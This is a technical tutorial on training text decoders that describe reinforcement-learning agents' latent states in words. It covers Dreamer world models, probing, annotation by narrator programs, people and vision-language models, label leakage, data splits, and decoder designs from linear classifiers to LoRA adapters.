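# Training Decoders to Describe an Agent's Latent States in Words

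## Agents, latent states and what a text decoder does

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many current agents learn only from images and a reward signal, and they store what they retain about their surroundings in a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that no person can read. If a household robot is about to wipe a table, for example, a person can't tell from its vector whether it contains the fact that a glass is standing there. A text decoder is meant to reveal such information. It is a second neural network, trained separately from the agent to turn these vectors into sentences.

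### An agent with a partial view

In this example, an agent faces east on a floor of square cells and sees only the cells ahead of it and to either side. At step 1, a red key lies ahead and to the left. The agent moves forward one cell, and at step 2 the key is directly to its left, at the edge of its view. The agent turns right. At step 3, the key is directly behind it, and the new image shows bare floor and a wall.

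An agent that chose its actions from the latest image alone would now have lost the key. Most agents that work from images are in this position, since a single image, as Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, point out, does not generally reveal the full state of the environment. The usual answer is a recurrent network, which carries a vector $h_t$ from each step to the next:

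$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $f$ the learned update and $\pi$ the policy, the part of the agent that picks actions. The vector $h_t$ is a latent state, a summary of what the agent has observed so far. For the latent state to keep track of the key, $h_2$ must encode "key on the left", and the update at step 3 must combine that with "turned right" to give "key behind". The equations don't guarantee this. Training shapes $f$ to earn reward, so if keys never affected reward, $h_3$ may contain no information about the key.

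### World models and imagined rollouts

Some agents also contain a world model, a learned network that predicts how the latent state will change under the agent's actions. The best-known family is Dreamer, whose third version, the work of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Its latent state has two parts, and it arises like this:

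$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{(with the image)} \\
\hat z_t &\sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{(without it)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The deterministic part $h_t$ depends only on earlier steps and not on the current image, unlike the $h_t$ of the simpler agent above. The stochastic part $z_t$ is sampled from a distribution that depends on the current image. The pair $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$ is the posterior latent, and the policy acts on the whole pair. The prior latent is $(h_t, \hat z_t)$, where $\hat z_t$ is a guess at $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone.

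Hafner and colleagues, who introduced this two-part design in a 2018 paper, argued that each part covers a weakness of the other. A purely random state has trouble retaining information over many steps, while a purely deterministic one can represent only a single future and lets a planner exploit the model's errors. In the key example, one would expect the image at step 3 to contribute the floor and wall through $z_3$, while the key has to come through $h_3$. If the agent were about to enter a room for the first time, the prior would have to spread its probability over several possible contents, so one sample might contain a ball and the next an empty floor.

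During training, the world model learns to reconstruct the image from the latent state and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A further loss term pulls the prior and posterior distributions together. It acts mainly on the prior, with a weight of 1, so that the prior learns to predict what the image will show. A weaker pull on the posterior, with a weight of 0.1, makes the posterior easier to predict. Once the prior is good enough, the model can run without images. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this procedure as a loop that starts from a posterior latent. The policy chooses an action, the model uses it to compute the next $h$ and draws the next $\hat z$ from the prior, and the new pair goes back to the policy for the next step. The resulting sequence of latent states is an imagined rollout.

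Suppose the agent imagines two more right turns from step 3. It would then be facing north, and if the model has kept track of the key, the latent state for step 5 should represent a red key directly ahead, although no image since step 2 has shown one. Dreamer learns its behaviour almost entirely from imagined sequences like this, each about 16 steps long. The second version, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), could run 2,500 of these sequences in parallel on one graphics processor, partly because it did not have to generate images for them. Without those images, people cannot see the futures the agent imagines.

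*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent design with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The paper also uses the symbol $h_t$, but for the transformer's output at special "agent tokens", which feed the policy. Anyone fitting a decoder to such a model therefore has to decide again which vectors to read.

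### The text decoder

A decoder takes a latent state $s$ and assigns probabilities to sentences $y$, one word (or piece of a word) at a time:

$$p_\psi(y \mid s) = \prod_n p_\psi(y_n \mid y_{<n}, s)$$

To train the decoder, researchers run the agent, record its latent state at each step, and annotate each state with a sentence that is true of the environment at that moment, usually generated by a program with access to the simulator. This gives pairs $(s_i, y_i)$. Training then adjusts the decoder's parameters $\psi$ to make the recorded sentences probable, by minimising $-\sum_i \log p_\psi(y_i \mid s_i)$. If training succeeds, the decoder receives $s_3$ and outputs "the red key is behind me". The word "me" comes from the first-person annotations and is not a self-report. If the annotations had been in the third person, the decoder would have output "the red key is behind the agent".

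Decoders differ in their inputs and outputs. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) used a decoder that takes a question along with $h_t$ and outputs a one-word answer. They scored the answer at the last step of an episode, when the object the question was about might be out of view. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) translated a whole sequence of Dreamer's latent states into a description of what happens during that sequence.

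A decoder's position relative to the agent matters most for interpreting its output. The agent computes a latent state from an image, then an action from the latent state. The decoder reads the latent state but feeds nothing back, so deleting it would not change how the agent chooses actions. While the decoder trains, either the agent's parameters are frozen or a stop-gradient blocks the decoder's training signal from reaching the agent. Barker and Leonetti instead let the signal flow into the world model by default and treat detaching it as the alternative. The latent states are then shaped partly by pressure to be translatable, so a good translation is weaker evidence about what the world model would have encoded without that pressure.

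Dreamer already has an image decoder, which reconstructs pixels from the latent state. It is part of the world model and helps shape the latent states. Unlike a text description, the reconstructed image can include only what is in the camera's view. At step 3, even a perfect reconstruction shows floor and wall but not the key behind the agent.

There is a ceiling on what any decoder can recover. The latent state is computed from past images and actions and from nothing else about the episode, so for any property $Y$ of the environment

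$$I(Y; s_t) \le I(Y;\, x_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If the red key never came into view and nothing else hinted at it, then a correct sentence about where it lies owes everything to base rates.

### Decodable, and used by the policy

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from frozen latent states, and a text decoder is a probe whose output is language. The idea is older than deep learning. Das and colleagues place it in the tradition of neural population decoding, in which neuroscientists recover a quantity from the joint activity of many cells. The earliest work they cite is by Georgopoulos and colleagues, who in 1986 read the direction of a monkey's reach from its motor cortex. The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio,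 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to each layer of an image-recognition network without letting them influence the network, and compared them to thermometers.

One of their examples shows why it always matters which class of decoders is meant. A photograph of a lion and a dump of the file's raw bytes contain the same information, but a person in the savannah could recognize the danger only from the photograph. Similarly, later layers of a network cannot contain more information about a picture than earlier ones, yet in a network with 50 layers the probes' error at naming the object fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, because the information had become easier to extract. A probe may also fail because it is too weak, so *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats failure as poor evidence that the information is absent.

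Even when a text decoder is accurate, its accuracy shows only that the latent state contains the information it describes, not that the agent uses it. Suppose an agent's latent state consists of two numbers: $u$, which is 1 when the cell ahead is free, and $v$, which gives the position of the red key. The policy steps forward when $u = 1$ and turns when $u = 0$. A decoder can read the key's position from $v$ without error, but replacing $v$ with noise would not change the agent's behavior.

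So there are two claims to keep apart. Write $Z$ for the latent state and $Y$ for the property, here the position of the key. $Y$ is decodable from $Z$ by a class of decoders $G$ when some member of the class predicts $Y$ better with $Z$ than is possible without it:

$$\min_{g \in G} \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(g(Z), Y)] \;<\; \min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(c, Y)]$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $c$ a fixed guess. $Y$ is used by the policy when changing the information about $Y$ inside $Z$, and leaving the rest alone, changes what the agent does:

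$$\pi(a \mid Z) \neq \pi(a \mid Z_{Y \to y'})$$

where $Z_{Y \to y'}$ is the latent state after an edit that makes it carry the value $y'$. The first claim is about prediction, and recorded data are enough to test it. The second is causal and calls for an intervention, a deliberate change to the latent state.

In practice, a latent state can contain information that the agent doesn't use. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a digit-recognition network before training it and found that the random features of its early layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, even though the network had not yet learned to use information about digits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that representations in trained networks can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Dreamer-type agents seem especially prone to this. In the 2020 version, the world model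 stays fixed while the policy learns, so the policy doesn't affect what the latent states contain. Training those states to reproduce the image will fill them with anything visible, whether or not it bears on a decision.

### Translating without a dictionary

The first well-known attempt to put an agent's vectors into English involved a related choice. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors, for example two cars that must cross the same intersection without seeing each other. They called this code "neuralese". They had no paired data, because nobody speaks both neuralese and English. They also couldn't simply match the messages an agent and a person would send in the same situation, since the two might be following different strategies.

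They therefore matched messages by the beliefs they induce. Let $x_a$ be the speaker's situation and $x_b$ the listener's. A message $m$ gives a listener who reasons by Bayes' rule a belief about the speaker, $\beta(m, x_b) = p(x_a \mid m, x_b)$. The best translation of an agent's message $m_r$ is the human phrase $m_h$ that minimises

$$q(m_r, m_h) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(m_r, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(m_h, X_b)\big) \right]$$

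where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two beliefs agree and grows as they come apart.

Andreas and colleagues wanted people to form true beliefs about the system, so they chose not to match messages by the actions the messages produce. They explain why with a toy case. One language has a word for every shape, the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides, and the listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. The most accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", but in this game "few" makes the listener pull the right lever, so a translator that aimed only for good outcomes would have to mislead the listener. Andreas and colleagues accepted some loss of reward to avoid this. They proved that in idealised games, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most $\sqrt{2D}$ when $q$ is at most $D$.

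The method worked in practice, but only modestly on the driving game. In the test, a simulated human listener had to guess from a translated message which of two situations the speaker had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% when the message originally came from a person.

Missing pairs are largely not a problem for latent states, at least in simulation, because the simulator stores the position of every object. A program can therefore write "the red key is behind me" at the same step at which the agent's vector is $s_3$. This is one reason so much of the work uses games, four of which recur. MiniGrid is a library of small grid worlds with walls, doors, keys and balls, where the agent normally sees only the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it. BabyAI builds on MiniGrid and adds instructions in a small artificial subset of English,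 such as "go to the red ball". Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game on randomly generated maps, where the agent has to find food and water, gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters. Minecraft is a commercial three-dimensional game of mining and building in a practically endless world. It became a landmark for world models when the third version of Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer learned to collect diamonds there from scratch, without human data.

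## Writing the annotations and collecting the training pairs

A decoder learns from thousands of latent states, each paired with a sentence. The sentences can come from a narrator, from people, or from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text. A narrator is a program that composes annotations from the simulator's true state. Writing the program takes effort, but it can then produce sentences with almost no further effort. Barring bugs, its annotations contain no factual errors, but they cover only what its templates provide for. People can describe whatever they notice, but they are slow and make mistakes. A vision-language model can also describe almost anything, far more cheaply than people can, but its mistakes are easy to miss because they are written fluently.

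### From simulator fields to a sentence

*Open Door*, a page of the Farama Foundation's BabyAI documentation, explains that the simulator encodes each grid cell as three numbers, which give the object's type, colour and state. For a door, state 0 means open, 1 closed and 2 locked. The cell's place in the grid gives the object's position. One further number gives the agent's direction, with 0 for east, 1 for south, 2 for west and 3 for north. If the agent learns from pixels, the software draws these codes as a picture, so only the narrator uses the numbers.

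Take the agent from the earlier example at step 3, when it has turned south and the red key lies behind it. Suppose the room also has a blue door in its east wall, which was in view at step 1. With columns counted from the left and rows from the top, the narrator reads:

| Object | Fields | Column, row |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | direction 1 (south) | 4, 4 |
| Key | key, red, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Door | door, blue, 1 (closed) | 8, 4 |

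These positions are absolute, and a first-person sentence needs relative ones. Let $d$ be the object's position minus the agent's, and $f$ a step of one cell forward, which is $(0, 1)$ when the agent faces south. A step to the agent's right is then $r = (-f_y, f_x) = (-1, 0)$, and

$$\text{ahead} = d \cdot f, \qquad \text{right} = d \cdot r$$

For the key, $d = (0, -1)$, which is $-1$ cells ahead and 0 to the right, so the key is directly behind the agent. For the door, $d = (4, 0)$, which is 0 cells ahead and $-4$ to the right, so the door is four cells to the left. The template is "the {status} {colour} {type} is {place}", with the status left blank for anything but a door. It produces "the red key is behind me" and "the closed blue door is on my left".

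Even with a template this small, the sentence is ambiguous if the room contains two red keys, unless the narrator adds a distance or always picks the nearer one. Choosing at random between "behind me" and "at my back" makes the text more natural, but the decoder can't predict the choice from any latent state, so the variation adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss on every such sentence.

The instruction that BabyAI gives the agent, such as "open the blue door", can't replace an annotation because it stays the same however the room changes. A decoder trained on it would learn to report the instruction. If the agent receives the instruction as an input, the decoder can recover it easily, and doing so reveals little about what the agent has retained of the room.

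In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) formally defined the narrator as a function $L$ that maps the environment's true state $e_t$ to a description, $\ell_t = L(e_t)$. They needed it for a different purpose, which was to reward agents for reaching states with new descriptions. They call it an oracle because its output is always true of the current state, though it may be irrelevant to the task. Some states get an empty description, and others get several, such as "open the door" and "open the red door".

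Their BabyAI annotator can produce 652 messages, of which an agent needs only 6 to 12 to complete a given task. It outputs a message when the agent completes an action, such as opening a door or picking up a ball. This works for exploration, but it leaves most steps without a sentence to train a decoder on, and no message describes a key that the agent has only seen from across the room. An annotator for latent states should describe conditions, such as a key being in view, as well as events.

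Some games come with their own text. Mu and colleagues also used MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. They did not have to write the messages, because the game's developers had written them decades earlier for human players. On one group of tasks, skilled agents encountered around 60 messages, of which 5 to 10 were needed for success. Others were like "That is a silly thing to zap". The messages are scattered through low-level game code and are hard to list in full, so researchers who rely on them do not know their decoder's vocabulary in advance.

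*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2025) uses two narrator programs for Crafter, Minecraft and a household grid world. One describes the current observation, including the agent's position, inventory, health and field of view, and the other describes what changed since the previous step. The aim was again to guide exploration, and the world model received the descriptions of changes as input alongside the image. A decoder trained on that model could therefore succeed by recovering text the model had been given. Annotations have to stay out of the agent's inputs when the aim is to find out what it has extracted from pixels.

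### What Minecraft simulators expose

A narrator can describe only the fields it can read, and in Minecraft these depend on the software. MineRL's *General Information* says that most of the package's environments return only an RGB image, which leaves a narrator nothing to describe. CraftJarvis' *General Information* lists many more fields, including the agent's location, nearby blocks and creatures, health, inventory, and what the agent has mined, crafted or killed. MineDojo's *Observation Space* includes nearby tools and the source of any damage.

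*Observation Space*, the documentation of another Minecraft simulator, gives an especially detailed list. It adds the agent's orientation and hunger, the sounds around it, the biome (the type of landscape) and the block or creature it is looking at. It also lists visible creatures separately from all creatures within a given distance, so a narrator that reads only the list of visible creatures won't mention a zombie behind a wall.

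Most of the gaps are in the block data. The simulator reports only the blocks in a cube three blocks wide around the agent. MineDojo does the same by default, though users can enlarge the region, for example to nine blocks each way. The image shows much more. With the default setting, a narrator cannot mention a tree ten blocks ahead, even if the tree fills the screen and the latent state almost certainly encodes it. *Observation Space* lists only coordinates and a name for each block, with no field for whether a door is open or what a chest contains. There is also no record of what came into view earlier, so a narrator has to compile one to describe what an agent could remember.

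### Sentences from people

The best-known human annotations of game play come from Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. For *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) had 12 players from three continents think aloud as they played. The players uploaded their recordings to a transcription service and matched their own utterances to specific actions, which produced 225 pairs. Ehsan and colleagues derived a grammar from these sentences instead of training on them directly. Its rules generate similar sentences from the state before an action, the action and the state after it. The decoder's training text therefore came from an automatic narrator with human phrasing. The grammar also provided a known correct rule for every test case, which free speech would not have done.

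Two years later, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) did train on human sentences in *Automated Rationale Generation*, using more than 2,000 from 60 participants. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on the microphone so that each explanation was tied to one state. Software transcribed the explanations, and players could correct the transcript immediately and again at the end. A "redo" button let them reuse an explanation when they repeated a move. Sessions averaged about 36 minutes, so the 60 participants spent about 36 hours producing some 2,000 sentences, or roughly a minute per sentence, including the tutorial and final review. At that rate, 100,000 sentences would take about 1,800 hours.

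Both Frogger models received information about the game rather than a network's activations. The first received the move, along with the frog's coordinates and the board layout before and after it. The second received the board as a string of symbols, plus the frog's position, latest action and remaining lives. If two agents made the same move on the same board with the same number of lives left, the model would receive the same input for both, whatever their networks contained. The sentences also give a human player's reasons for a move, and Ehsan and colleagues state that such rationales need not reveal how the agent reached its decision. The two corpora are useful examples of how to collect speech, but they are not evidence that anyone can read a latent state.

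Speech recorded during human play could still be used to train a decoder. Researchers would replay the recorded images and actions through the frozen agent and pair each resulting latent state with what the player was saying at that moment. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) provides this kind of data, with vision, speech and action aligned in time. However, the latent states would reflect a person's route through the game, and the agent might rarely enter similar states when playing by itself. Having people annotate videos of the agent's own episodes avoids this problem.

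Captions of single images are quicker to collect than explanations, and Yan, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, collected far more of them. They had about 2 billion frames of recorded interaction in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D interior with toys and furniture. Crowd workers captioned 78,000 of these frames, about one in 25,000, paying particular attention to one randomly chosen object in each.

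Yan and colleagues also trained on frames that had no human captions. Their captioning network proposed a caption for such a frame, and a second network tried to reconstruct the frame from the caption alone. In another version, the second network had to pick out the captioned frame from among many. The captioning network received a reward when the second network succeeded and when a language model rated the caption as plausible English. This extra training helped about as much as tripling the number of human captions. The captioning network took images as input, so its captions could cover only what the camera showed at that moment. A similar method might work for latent states, which are as plentiful as frames, but the experiment did not test this.

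The experiment also provides a measure of human error. Because the simulator records the objects in each image and their colours, Yan and colleagues could count how many of the colour-object pairs in a caption, such as "green duck", were in the image. Trained on all 78,000 captions, their models did better on this count than the people who wrote them.

### Sentences from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can work from the image alone, but researchers using a simulator can also give it privileged state, meaning simulator information that the agent does not receive. To write navigation instructions for *EmbRACE-3K*, a dataset of tasks in large virtual environments, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the agent's current view, its pose, a list of surrounding objects, and constraints on visibility and reasoning. A prompt for annotations would need the same inputs but would ask the model to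 describe the situation instead of writing a task.

With the object list, the model does not have to guess from pixels whether the thing on the shelf is a ball or an orange. But the list also lets the model mention an object in the next room, which is presumably one reason for the visibility constraints. The image shows details that no field records, such as a cluttered table or a half-open door. The model's wording will vary more than a template's, and the model may add plausible details that are false. The check that Yan and colleagues used on human captions works here too. A script can extract every colour and object from the generated sentences and compare them with the simulator's records. It will miss errors about anything the simulator does not record, so people still have to read a sample.

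In robotics, FOREWARN used labels written by hand, while DILLO used labels written by a model. A real robot often has no simulator state for a narrator to read.

### Labels that go beyond what the agent observed

A correct narrator's sentences are true of the environment, but they can easily include details that the agent's images and actions don't reveal. A latent state can contain only what those images and actions reveal.

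In the earlier example, the red key is behind the agent at step 3. The agent then steps forward, still facing away from the key, and the simulator moves the key to the far corner of the room, at column 1, row 1. The narrator reads the new position and outputs "the red key is behind me and to the right". Nothing in the agent's images or actions indicates that the key has moved. In another episode with the same images and actions, the key may have stayed in place. The agent's latent states have the same distribution in both episodes, so the decoder receives the same kind of input with two different target sentences.

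The loss from the previous section is then lowest when the decoder's probabilities match the frequencies in the data:

$$p_\psi(y \mid s) = P(Y = y \mid S = s)$$

Suppose the simulator moves the key in 30% of such episodes, to one of three corners with equal probability. The best possible decoder assigns a probability of 0.7 to "behind me" and 0.1 to each corner. If it has to output its most probable sentence, it will always output "behind me" and be wrong 30% of the time. No agent or decoder could do better, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from these errors that the agent forgets where keys are or that the decoder needs more training.

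It would be worse if the simulator always moved the key to the same corner. The decoder would learn that a key that has just gone out of view is in that corner, and its sentences would always be correct. They would suggest that the agent keeps track of a key it cannot see, even if the latent state contained only the agent's position and the fact that the key was behind it a step ago, and the decoder supplied the key's new location.

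There are three remedies. The narrator can describe only what the agent observes, it can describe each object as the agent last saw it, or it can output "unknown" where the agent has no way to tell. To see how they differ, let the agent turn right at step 5, so that it faces west. Its view extends three cells to either side. The cell where the key used to be is two cells to its right and is visibly empty, while the corner with the key in it is just out of view. The labels for the place of the key are then:

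| Step | True state | In view only | Last seen | Last seen, or "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | on my left | on my left | on my left | on my left |
| 3 | behind me | (nothing) | behind me | behind me |
| 4, key moved | behind me and to the right | (nothing) | behind me | behind me |
| 5, old place empty | ahead and to the right | (nothing) | on my right | unknown |

The simplest remedy is to label only what is in view. In MiniGrid, the agent's observation marks the cells hidden behind walls, so the narrator can leave out their contents. But a decoder trained on these labels can never reveal what the agent remembers, because the training data contain no sentence about anything out of view. A looser version also describes objects the agent saw earlier, but at step 4 it gives the key's true new position, which the agent could not have observed.

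For last-seen labels, the narrator keeps a record of every object's state at the moment it was last in view, and updates the relative direction as the agent moves. The label is then a function of the agent's own history:

$$y_t = g(x_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$$

An agent that had retained everything would have the information needed for every one of these labels. If a decoder gets them wrong, either the agent has lost the information or the decoder is too weak to extract it. The sentences should make the tense clear ("I last saw the red key behind me"), since otherwise some will be false. At step 5, clear tense isn't enough, because the image shows that the record is out of date.

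The label "unknown" fits objects that have never been in view, objects that are missing from their last known place, and things that move by themselves. If a cow in Crafter wanders off, a world model might predict quite well where it has gone, and a last-seen label would count this prediction as a mistake. However, "unknown" can become too common. If 80% of the labels are "unknown", a decoder that always outputs "unknown" is right 80% of the time, so accuracy on the other labels has to be reported separately. The label records what an ideal observer could tell from the same history and does not measure the agent's own uncertainty.

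Asking people which text they prefer will not expose labels that attribute too much to the agent. In their 2019 Frogger study, Ehsan and colleagues trained one version of their model on a seven-by-seven window around the frog, which was all a learning agent needed to play well, and another on the entire board. They then asked participants which version's explanations gave them more confidence in the agent. Participants chose the whole-board version by 48 to 15, and by similar margins when asked about mistakes and unexpected behaviour. Its explanations were also more detailed, which may account for much of the difference. Still, people trusted the agent more when the text drew on information that a learning agent would not have needed and might not have had.

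### Words missing from the labels

A decoder cannot learn to report anything that is missing from its annotations. In Barker and Leonetti's system, the decoder's vocabulary consists only of the words their narrator can output. A decoder built on a pretrained language model has a larger vocabulary, but its training does not connect the words missing from the annotations to latent states.

To test the effect of removing a word from the training captions, Yan and colleagues took out every caption whose image or text contained a drum, then put a limited number back. With 585 drum captions, a network also trained on uncaptioned frames mentioned a drum in about 70% of the images that had one, compared with just over 20% for a network trained on captions alone. Drums had always been visible in the frames, but the networks lacked the connection to the word.

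The same applies to a narrator. MiniGrid has lava cells, which end the episode when the agent steps on them. If the templates cover only BabyAI's four types of object, which Farama Foundation's *Action Obj Door* lists as ball, box, door and key, then the decoder will describe an agent at the edge of a lava pool by mentioning a box on its left. A reader could easily conclude that the agent has not registered the lava. One precaution is to include negative sentences such as "there is no lava in view", so that readers don't have to interpret the absence of any mention of lava. Another is to store the simulator's raw fields along with the latent states and run the narrator afterwards, as Barker and Leonetti did during training. If someone later notices that a word is missing, they can add it by writing a new template and retraining the decoder, without running the agent again.

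### Which episodes to record

The latent state and the simulator's fields have to come from the same step, and some software makes this easy. *Observation*, part of the documentation for the robot simulator ManiSkill, describes a mode that returns the true state and the camera data together. A one-step misalignment is easy to introduce and hard to notice, because most sentences remain true from one step to the next. It does the most damage just after a door opens or a key changes hands.

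A well-trained agent's recordings contain few failures. If it fails in 2% of episodes, 1,000 episodes include about 20 failures, so a decoder trained on them has few examples of the situations where a description would be most useful. Researchers can add failures by starting episodes from unusual positions, using harder layouts, or replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. Barker and Leonetti gathered the data for one of their experiments entirely with random actions. Earlier checkpoints of the agent are a poor source of failures, even though they fail more often, because their networks encode the world differently from the final network, which is the one the decoder is meant for.

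Rare sentences require a similar decision. In the 2017 Frogger study, Ehsan and colleagues copied training examples until every rule of their grammar had 1,000. This keeps common sentences from dominating the training data, but it also makes the decoder overestimate the probability of rare events. If a situation occurs in 1% of steps and in half of the training data, the decoder's odds for it will be 99 times too high. Ehsan and colleagues set aside their test examples before copying, which kept duplicates of them out of the training data. This order is important, as is keeping the test set at natural frequencies.

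### Splitting by episode and by layout

Each recorded episode has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because consecutive latent states are often nearly identical and have the same label. If 80% of the steps were instead assigned to training at random, a step from the middle of an episode would have a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. The decoder could then score well by reproducing the neighbour's memorized label.

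That is still not enough if every episode takes place in the same rooms. A decoder could learn the map, read only the agent's position from the latent state, and fill in the doors and furniture from its own parameters. The 2017 Frogger model chose the right rule in 69% to 80% of test cases, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common one. But the test cases came from the same three maps as the training cases, so the results are open to this doubt. Barker and Leonetti likewise used a single Crafter world throughout each run.

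Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, used a stricter split. They trained a network on one Frogger map and tested it on three others, where the chance of an obstacle in any cell was 25%, 50% or 75%. Their network translated sentences into states and actions, the reverse of what a decoder does, to advise an agent on maps it had not yet learned. They also limited each recorded state to the nine cells around the frog, to make the network less likely to pick up features of the training map. They used sentences from simulated annotators because they wanted to study the effect of mistakes and could not control how often real people make them.

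Splitting the data by layout takes almost no effort in grid worlds. A number called the seed determines each random layout, and tools such as EnvPool, which runs many environments in parallel, let the user set the seed for each environment. Researchers can therefore reserve a block of seeds for testing before they record anything. They should also note which layouts the agent saw during its own training. The agent may have stored parts of those layouts in its weights, in which case its latent state can reflect a room it has not entered in the current episode.

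## Building and training the decoder while the agent stays fixed

Once researchers have paired latent states with annotations, they have to choose a network that produces the annotations from the states. Published decoders range from a single linear layer to a language model with 11 billion parameters. The four designs below are ordered from low to high capacity, which is the range of functions from latent states to text that a decoder can learn.

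### One classifier per property

The simplest decoder generates no text itself. It has a linear classifier for each property that the template needs, for example the place of the red key. The classifier computes a score for each possible value $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot s + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot s + b_j)}$$

If "behind me" is the most probable value, the template produces "the red key is behind me". Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and the biases $b_k$. For a latent state of 512 numbers and five possible values, there are 513 × 5 = 2,565 parameters, so a few thousand labelled states can be enough if they come from many different layouts.

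The sentences are always grammatical, and each fact has its own probability. But the classifiers work separately, so they can contradict each other, for example by placing the red key both in the agent's hand and behind it. They can also report only what their labels cover. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on a robot's predicted latent states to label planned movements as successes or failures. When they changed which grasps counted as successes, choosing movements with the classifier worked worse than choosing without it. Linear classifiers, however, typically fail by missing information that the latent state contains in a form no weighted sum can extract.

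### A recurrent decoder that takes a question

Before Das and colleagues, researchers usually built a separate probe for each property, and sometimes a different kind of network for each, such as a convolutional one to recover a map. Das and colleagues replaced these with one decoder for nine kinds of question, from "what shape is the green object?" to "are there the same number of tables as chairs?". It is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Its memory starts out as the agent's latent state, and it receives the question $q$ at every step:

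$$u_0 = h_t, \qquad u_k = \mathrm{LSTM}(u_{k-1}, q), \qquad p(\text{answer} \mid h_t, q) = \mathrm{softmax}(W u_K)$$

After a fixed number of steps $K$, the decoder outputs a probability for each possible one-word answer. The trainable parts are the question's word vectors, the LSTM and the output matrix $W$.

This design needs more varied data than a classifier does, because it has to learn what the questions mean. With 50 object types and 10 colours, the templates of Das and colleagues allow about 56,000 question-answer pairs. A program can easily generate many questions about each recorded state, but it takes effort to record enough different rooms for the answer to each question to vary.

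Decoders typically fail by answering from the question alone. If rooms have random contents, the number of tables seldom equals the number of chairs, so a decoder that always outputs "no" when asked whether they are equal will do well. Questions can also reveal facts about the room. "What shape is the green object?" makes sense only if the room contains exactly one green object, so the decoder has that fact before it reads the latent state.

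### A transformer that translates a sequence

Barker and Leonetti treat decoding as machine translation, with 16 consecutive latent states as the source text. A linear layer first converts each state into a fixed-width vector. A transformer encoder then relates the 16 vectors to one another, and a transformer decoder generates the sentence one word at a time, using the encoded states and the words it has already produced. Because the input covers a stretch of time, the output can describe events and their order.

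All of these parts start from random values, so the network has to learn English as well as the meaning of the latent states from the annotations. Barker and Leonetti ran their agents for about 250,000 steps in Crafter and 400,000 in a simulated kitchen. The Crafter run alone gives about 15,600 separate sequences of 16 steps each. At the pace of the second Frogger study, people would need about 260 hours to describe them all, so this design practically requires a narrator.

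A decoder like this learns the narrator's grammar long before it learns to tell similar situations apart. So when it fails, it typically produces a well-formed sentence about a common event instead of the unusual one that happened.

### An adapter into a pretrained language model

FOREWARN, the system of Wu and colleagues, starts from a model that already knows English, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. Ordinarily, this model's vision network turns an image into vectors that the language part can process alongside words. Wu and colleagues took out the vision network and put a frozen Dreamer world model in its place, followed by a single linear layer:

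$$e_t = A s_t + b$$

Each latent state becomes one vector $e_t$, which takes the place of a token (a word or word piece) in the decoder's input. The world model predicts 64 future states for a planned movement, but neighbouring states are nearly the same, so Wu and colleagues keep only 16. The decoder outputs a sentence such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".

The language model also has to adapt to its new input, but retraining all of it would be expensive, and with little data it would overfit. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

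$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A'$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A'$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Wu and colleagues used $r = 8$, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns requires training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Overall, they updated 0.2664% of the model's parameters, which is still around 29 million, over 10,000 times as many as in the five-value classifier.

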